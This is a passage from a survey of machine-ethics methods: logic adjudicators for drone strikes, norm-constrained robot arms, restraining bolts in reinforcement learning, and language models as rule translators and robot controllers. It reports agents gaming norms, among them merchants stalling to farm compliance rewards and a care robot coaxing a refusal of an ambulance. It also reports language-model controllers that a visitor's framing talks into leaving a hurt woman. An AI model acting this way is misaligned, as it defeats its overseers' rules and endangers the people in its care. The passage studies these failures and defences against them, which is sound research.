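| Low-altitude drone after repair | The men are civilians with a car engine | No |

The faulty drone's contradiction does little damage, because the adjudicator records it as something the drone believes and does not have to believe it too. The adjudicator then grades its own belief in a statement:

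1. At least one other agent believes the statement.
2. Believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgement.
3. Believing it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite.
4. Every agent believes it.

The adjudicator believes at level 3 that the good would not outweigh the harm, so it does not approve the attack. ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to reason about each report. This was a simulation with hand-written reports, and Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they took liberties in assuming that the machines could perceive so much.

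The verdict is right if the men are civilians, but the reasoning is weak. Two sources count against the attack and one counts for it, but one of the two against is the high-altitude drone, which reports that the building is empty. The radar and the repaired drone both contradict that. Without the mistaken report, the sources would be evenly split.

The grading also has technical faults. The published level after the faulty drone's report is 2, but nobody at that point believed that the good would outweigh the harm, so by the paper's definitions any belief that reached level 2 would also have reached level 3. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a view is more reasonable if more agents hold it, but their formula requires only that for every agent on one side there is an agent on the other. The same agent can be matched with every agent on the opposing side, so one drone could balance ten.

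They also discuss an objection based on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows, roughly, that no method of combining several people's preferences can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. They reply that the adjudicator receives arguments, not just preferences, and can reject a weak argument. This is a good reply in principle, but in this scenario the levels depend on which agents believe what, and the adjudicator never rejects the report that the building is empty.

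### Where four researchers agree and disagree

In 2023 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote a joint position with Nallur and Dennis. The four agree that logic can capture ethical reasoning well enough for many applications, and that most current systems whose decisions have ethical impact should use a formal method. They also agree that testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after release are essential for now, because it is often hard to tell whether a principle applies to a concrete situation. They would be extremely wary of letting machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

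Dennis disagrees with Bringsjord and Govindarajulu about how far proof can go. She argues that a system that acts only on proofs still needs validation, because people have to describe the consequences of each action and may describe them wrongly, as she and her colleagues did with the smart home that would not evacuate. She would use rigorous reasoning about every decision in some settings and a simple governor in others. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want a future in which only formally verified systems may take actions with ethical impact.

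Nallur objects to the first of the four steps, choosing a theory, because several principles may apply to one case and there may never be a fixed procedure for picking between them. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that, as far as they can tell, any two of the main ethical theories are inconsistent with each other, and that they have no finished solution. Nallur would let the robot follow the principle that the people affected prefer. This is of limited help when those people disagree, as in his own example, where a caregiver wants to look in on a patient through a mobile video robot and the patient expects privacy in his bedroom.

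Bringsjord and Govindarajulu support their claim that artificial moral agents already exist with a theorem. Its definitions count any artificial agent capable of the four steps as a moral agent. Dennis and Nallur accept that the theorem follows from these definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by the term. A simpler objection is that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's 2017 work on double effect, which they cite as an example of the four steps in practice, simulated trolleys in software. It had no robot and no operating system, so it completed at most the first two steps.

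### A proposal from November 2026

Theorem provers give yes-or-no answers, while robots often have to choose the best of several acceptable actions. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose an architecture that does both. Norms mark out an acceptable region, and values determine the best choice inside it:

a*(s) = arg max v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

Here s is the situation, a is an action, v(s, a) is how well the action serves the robot's values, and AR is the acceptable region. Sileno and Zurek define an action as permitted if its permissibility can be proved from the norms, so a theorem prover could determine the boundary of the region and a planner could search within it.

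In Sileno and Zurek's two examples, the region contains either everything that is not forbidden or only what is expressly permitted or obligatory. Neither definition guarantees that the robot will fulfil an obligation. If calling an ambulance is obligatory and fetching the pasta is permitted, both actions are in the region, and a robot that assigns a higher value to fetching the pasta will do that instead. Designers would have to add a rule forbidding whatever is incompatible with an obligation. Sileno and Zurek leave such choices to the particular deontic logic.

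Sileno and Zurek's main addition is a treatment of agents with several roles, such as a parent who is also a teacher. Each role has its own norms, a way of combining its values and a way of resolving conflicts between its norms. A care robot might be both a household assistant that follows instructions and a carer that gets help for injured people. When the woman on the floor refuses an ambulance, the assistant's norms forbid the call and the carer's norms may require it, which would leave the acceptable region empty. A higher-level function then combines the values of both roles and determines which norm gives way. Sileno and Zurek compare this function to practical wisdom but do not specify how it works. They call their formalisation a sketch and have not built or tested it.

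## Formal norms over learned perception and learned behaviour

Suppose a care robot must stay out of Ada's bedroom while she is asleep. The robot can break this rule even if its theorem prover applies it correctly. The camera software may wrongly report that she is awake, so the prover starts from a false premise. Or the prover may correctly forbid entry, but the robot stops in the hall and reaches through the door with its arm, because nobody decided whether an arm counts as being in the room. Both are failures of grounding, the link between the symbols a reasoner uses and what the robot's sensors and motors do.

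In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues constrained a simulated robot arm with defeasible deontic logic, a logic of ranked rules, and measured both kinds of failure.

### A forbidden cell

The arm pushes a nine-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The centre cell is off limits. In every task the cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, so the shortest route runs through the centre.

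The rules can change with the colour of a sign. When the sign is yellow, the arm must first push the cube into a yellow cell. The sign then turns red and stops the arm if the cube has already been in the centre. Otherwise it turns green, and the arm may push the cube into the centre.

Each push involves these steps:

1. A camera takes a picture of the grid.
2. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, works out what each possible push would lead to. Its prediction is a long list of numbers that people cannot read.
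3. A *probe*, a smaller learned program, turns those numbers into a position for the cube.
4. The logic program derives what the rules forbid, and the planner flags every push that would break them.
5. The planner compares plans of up to three pushes. The arm carries out the first push of the best plan, and the process starts again.

The researchers compared three controllers, with 400 runs each. One ignored the flags. One treated them as a ban and discarded every flagged push. The third treated them as a penalty, which made a plan less attractive but did not rule it out. These are the results for the rule about the centre cell:

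| Treatment of the rule | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Ban | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of rules, the controller with the ban complied in 64.7% of runs. It reached the goal about as often as it complied because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the arm. It also responded to the sign, moving the cube into the centre at 7.4% of opportunities when the rules forbade this, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

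Perception errors caused most of the violations. When the researchers gave the controller the cube's true position from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. A cube in the middle of a cell has about 2.2 centimetres to spare on each side, and the predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. Adding a four-centimetre margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often. But in the worst 1% of cases the error was 19 centimetres or more, and a margin that wide would leave the cube no permitted position on the grid.

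Perception errors also led the logic program to derive duties that did not apply. One rule requires a cube in the centre to leave it. The program derived this duty 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. A care robot with the same error rate that reported its own mistakes to a nurse would file more false reports than true ones. The 129 cases exclude real violations that the probe missed, because the program derived no duty from them.

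In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during the run that sent the cube back to its starting cell, and they cancelled any green sign. The cube was in the centre when this happened in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had permission to be there. Under the duty to leave, it was out by the next step in 114 of the 152. The controller coped well, but legislatures that revoke a permission without notice normally give people time to comply before treating them as offenders.

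The logic itself was fast. A verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push.

### What counts as being in the cell

"Stay out of the centre cell" seems as clear as a rule can be, yet an engineer has to decide which part of the cube must stay out, and when. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of the controller with the ban under four readings:

| The rule applies to | When the cube is at rest | Along its whole path |
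|---|---|---|
| The centre of the cube | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube | 83.3% | 65.5% |

Scores for the same cube movements differ by 32.3 percentage points between the most lenient reading and the strictest. A manufacturer could therefore accurately report either almost perfect compliance or a failure in every third run. The researchers did not rerun the tasks under each reading, so the figures show how much the scoring can vary, but not how the arm's behaviour would. An arm that planned by the lenient reading would probably have cut corners.

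Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule should come with the measurement its writers had in mind. That would help, but lawmakers would have to think about cube edges and camera frames, and engineers usually discover such questions only while building the system.

### How a penalty differs from a ban

The controller with the penalty scored each plan by the distance that would remain between the cube and its goal, and added 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, for every violation. The lowest score won. Suppose it has two plans (the distances are made up):

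- The detour breaks no rule and leaves the cube 20 centimetres from the goal.
- The short cut breaks one rule and leaves it 5 centimetres away.

The ban removes the short cut, so the arm takes the detour. With the penalty, the short cut scores 5 + 6.7 = 11.7. The detour scores 20, and lower scores are better, so the arm breaks the rule. A penalty of 16 centimetres would raise the short cut's score to 21, and the arm would take the detour. But if the detour left the cube 30 centimetres away, the arm would take the short cut even with this larger penalty. Whether a penalty stops the robot from breaking a rule therefore depends on its other options.

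Penalties can also weaken a filter that corrects actions just before the robot takes them. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes a filter that replaces the planned action u_base with

u* = arg min ( ‖u − u_base‖² + η Ψ(x, u) )

Here x is the situation, Ψ is the weighted size of all norm violations, and η sets how strongly they count. The first term keeps the correction small. The paper describes the filter as making the smallest change that makes an action acceptable, but that holds only if η is large enough.

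Suppose a robot must stop at least 1.5 metres from a patient's bed, and its planner proposes to stop closer. With distances in metres and a weight of 1, the filter moves the stopping point back by at most η/2, which is half a metre if η is 1. A robot that would have stopped 30 centimetres too close ends up in the right place, but one that would have stopped a metre too close is still half a metre too close. The filter therefore corrects small breaches completely and serious ones only partly, although the serious ones most need correcting. *Mechanical Conscience* justifies gradual correction on the grounds that norms such as fairness are hard to state as strict limits. That is a reasonable argument for fairness, but a poor one here, because a minimum distance from a patient is easy to state as a strict limit.

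### Rewards, punishments and restraining bolts

The arm's world model is learned, but its planner is an ordinary search program. Other robots also learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a number after each one, positive for a reward or negative for a punishment. Over many attempts it learns a *policy*, which specifies an action for each situation, with the goal of maximising the total. Later rewards count for less in this total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts as 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35.

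Engineers can give a learning agent an ethical governor by attaching a *normative supervisor*, which uses a theorem prover to find which actions comply with the norms and corrects the agent's choice when it does not. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor to judge the agent's actions and punish violations instead of blocking them. An agent that learns from punishment can avoid situations in which every available action breaks a norm, whereas a filter on single actions intervenes only once the agent is in such a situation. But the prover has to run at every new state during training, which is slow, and the method does not account for norms with deadlines.

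A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, restrains an agent without running a prover. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) separates the agent from the authority that restrains it, and each describes the world in its own terms. The authority writes its requirements in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until". Software translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records how much of the requirement the agent has met so far. The agent earns an extra reward when it satisfies the formula.

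Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that such rewards can backfire when a norm is conditional. In their example, the agent is a merchant who gets 50 points for collecting an item and 100 for selling it at a market. The norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant also gets r points for every step at which it has not broken the norm. It starts in an area where bandits attack, and has three main policies:

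- It can obey, by collecting only ore and selling it.
- It can disobey, by collecting and selling both ore and wood.
- It can stall, by trying to escape from the bandits in a way that never works, until the game ends after 15 attempts and it loses 50 points.

With γ = 0.9, obeying beats disobeying only if r is more than 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103. Obeying beats stalling only if r is less than about 60, because the stalling merchant breaks no norm and collects r for five more steps. So no value of r meets both conditions. In their experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles to collect more of these rewards.

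The remedy is to punish violations and give nothing for compliance. Stalling then earns no points, and on the same figures any punishment above about 103 makes obeying the best policy. The formula in the bolt describes the violation. For the fall rule of the ALMI care robot, leaving out the woman's right to refuse, it would be

◇(floor ∧ (¬call U deadline))

which is true if at some point someone is on the floor and the robot does not call before the deadline. (◇ means "eventually" and U means "until".)

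However, a large enough reward can still outweigh a punishment. If each item sold for 200 points, the merchant would learn to leave the trees alone only if the punishment exceeded 156, so a merchant trained with a punishment of 110 would learn to cut them down.

### Setting the punishments

Choosing punishments by trial and error becomes difficult when norms conflict. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan start from a ranking of the norms and compute the smallest punishments that enforce it. They prove that the resulting policy minimises violations of the top norm first, then of the next one, and so on, with violations counting less the later they occur.

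In one test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. When it had only the second duty, it circled near its home until time ran out. When it had both, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided another that would have led to more goods.

The computed punishments were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller punishment, probably because the merchant already had something to gain from going to market. An inspector who read only the punishments would rank the two norms in the wrong order. Computing the punishments for two norms on a small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

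Another problem with a strict ranking is that a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions first should never leave the garage, because any trip is riskier than staying parked. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use this example to argue for a looser ranking. Their program tries 100 sets of punishments and scores the resulting behaviour. Compliance with a norm counts ten times as much as compliance with the norm one rank below, so a large improvement in the lower norm can make up for slightly more violations of the higher one. The factor of ten is also a choice, and it would need justification if the higher norm were about collisions.

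They tested the method on the video game Pac-Man, where players can earn extra points by eating ghosts. Agents without norms ate between three and four ghosts a game. A "vegan" norm forbade eating ghosts, and agents trained with punishments broke it less than once in a hundred games. With one of the two learning methods, the average score fell from 1,490 to 869, although the agent won more games.

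The researchers then added a more important norm, that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. This contradicts the vegan norm. The more successful learning method broke the new norm in 3.6% of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum the new norm allows. The other method broke it in 41% of games and won only 18% of its games. Both methods used the same norms, so formally correct norms did not ensure good behaviour when the learning method did not handle them well.

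An earlier normative supervisor, which corrected actions, averaged 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game in two tests. Those tests used a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid, so the comparison is only rough, but neither approach eliminated violations.

In all these games, the software that punishes the agent receives correct labels for what Pac-Man has eaten. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for real problems and that wrong labels would cause missed or undeserved punishments. If the robot arm's probe had supplied the labels, training would often have punished the arm for keeping the cube out of the centre. One set of norms allowed the Pac-Man agent to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Even with correct labels, the agent broke this rule about twice as often when it learned from images of the screen, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours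 look alike.

### Pinocchio and the loophole

Alcaraz (2026), *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, pairs a learning agent called Pinocchio, which pursues reward by any means, with an adviser called Jiminy Cricket. The adviser contains models of the people with a stake in the robot's conduct, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. After each action, these models produce arguments about whether a norm applies. If the agent has broken a norm and no argument establishes an exception, the adviser records a violation.

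The design builds on an agent by Neufeld that keeps two estimates for every action, one of future reward and one of future violations. The agent discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and picks the most rewarding of the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it considers only those with the fewest expected violations. If the expected violations from speeding exceed the limit, a taxi that works this way will not speed for any fare, whereas a taxi that is penalised for speeding would do so for a large enough fare. But if the limit is zero, the taxi may stay parked, and any higher limit requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Alcaraz calls the choice of limits in Neufeld's agent arbitrary.

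Alcaraz separates the two estimates because complying with a norm is an obligation, not a preference that the agent may trade off against its task. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give a philosophical argument for the same view in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They conclude that a single reward can express how good an act is, or perhaps a reason for it, but not an obligation, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either forbidden or not. The best policy as a whole is the natural standard for what the agent ought to do.

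That standard can be no better than the rewards it is based on. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. If it asks and learns that killing is the ethical act, it earns three points for killing. The best policy is to ask first and then do whichever act is said to be ethical, so if that act is killing, killing is morally right according to the example's rewards.

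Alcaraz also describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent learns to exploit the exceptions to a norm. Suppose the woman on the kitchen floor has not yet said whether she wants an ambulance, and the robot earns points for finishing the pasta. It might learn that asking "You don't want an ambulance, do you?" usually gets a no, which lets it go back to cooking. The adviser would record no violation, because she did refuse. Alcaraz doubts that writing the norms more carefully would be enough, since conceptual flaws in software have often gone unnoticed. The thesis proposes ways to limit norm avoidance and tests them in small artificial environments.

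### Language models as translators

All these methods need someone to write the norms in logic, and a language model can do that quickly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a model extract moral dilemmas from four classic novels and write each one as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver then checked three conditions:

1. P and D₁ can both hold.
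2. P and D₂ can both hold.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

Together these mean that the character can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed and 29 (16%) failed. The solver checks the formulas without reference to the text, so the failure rate does not measure translation errors. Some of the 29 may have accurately represented stories that allow a compromise, and some of the 156 may misrepresent the novel.

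The fall in the kitchen shows how a bad translation can pass. The robot ought to get the woman help and respect her refusal of an ambulance. It can do both by ringing her daughter, so the candidate should fail the third test. But if the language model writes into P that only an ambulance counts as help, the duties become incompatible and the candidate passes. To find such errors, a person has to compare the formulas with the story. The encoding also treats both duties as absolute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot express that one duty outweighs the other, which is the central issue in many dilemmas.

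The researchers used the 156 dilemmas to train a smaller language model. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and learned to produce more arguments like the ones it chose. They then gave the model moral questions from other sources.

| What the tests measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
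| Accepts a questionable framing from the user | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgement did not improve and got slightly worse on two measures. Someone who tested only whether it gave the same answer twice would have concluded that the training worked. The model was small and each version was trained only once, so larger models may respond differently.

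### Language models as controllers

A language model can also control the robot directly. It receives the camera image, the user's request and a list of rules in ordinary language, and proposes what to do next. Google DeepMind calls such a list a *robot constitution*. It has also published a benchmark, ASIMOV, that tests whether models recognise situations where a robot could hurt someone.

A language model can apply a written rule such as "do not embarrass visitors" without a definition of embarrassment. But the model also decides whether a rule applies, and users can influence that decision. Suppose the constitution requires the robot to get help for anyone who is hurt. A woman is lying on the floor, and a visitor says, "She's only resting." If the model accepts this description, the robot will leave her there without breaking any rule as the model interpreted it.

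Adding examples to the instructions may not help. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model four chosen examples, its verdicts changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted users' framings in 29.0%. The tests used written requests for advice and no robots, but accepting users' framings is at least as much of a concern for a robot that takes spoken instructions from whoever is in the room.

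One defence is a *shield*, a filter that enforces rules written in temporal logic while the system runs. Suppose the robot must not leave the kitchen while the hob is on. An automaton tracks the hob and the robot's location. If the language model proposes going to the bedroom, the shield rejects the step and can return the reason, and the model can then propose turning the hob off. The shield never processes the conversation, so the user cannot get around the rule by arguing with the robot.

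This protection holds only if the shield gets its facts independently of the language model. A sensor can detect whether the hob is on, but the model's reading of the scene may be the only source for "the woman is hurt", in which case the visitor's remark still reaches the shield through the model. The same problem arises if a language model translates the rules into temporal logic and nobody checks the result.

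### Rules or examples

Robots could also learn norms from examples of human behaviour or feedback, without anyone writing a rule. This suits norms that people follow easily but cannot define, such as how close to stand in a conversation, and it avoids long lists of exceptions.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan object that it is hard to collect enough examples and to ensure that they show ethical or legal behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an agent trained with human feedback may not carry its good behaviour over to new surroundings, and that it can justify a decision only by the fact that it maximised the reward. People might accept "I thought it was right" as a justification from a nurse, but they have less reason to accept it from a machine.

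Performance does not clearly favour explicit rules over learned norms. One Pac-Man agent that learned the vegan norm from examples broke it 0.03 times a game, compared with less than 0.01 for the agents with restraining bolts, but the mazes differed. The robot arm provides a stronger argument for explicit rules. Its log, like the ethical black box on Bremner's robot, recorded which rule had led to each decision and on what facts, so the researchers could identify the mistaken duties to leave the centre. If the arm had learned from examples to avoid the centre, they would have seen a cube moving strangely and had to guess why.

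Alcaraz's thesis combines the two approaches in an algorithm that takes a known norm, finds its exceptions in data about behaviour, and presents them as arguments that people can read and reject. This division seems sensible because people usually know the main rule but forget the exceptions. However, the algorithm would also reproduce bad habits in the data. If carers rarely called an ambulance for patients who complained a lot, it might list complaining as an exception, though someone reading the list could delete it.

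Explicit rules lose part of their advantage when a neural network checks whether their conditions hold, because the network learned to do this from examples.
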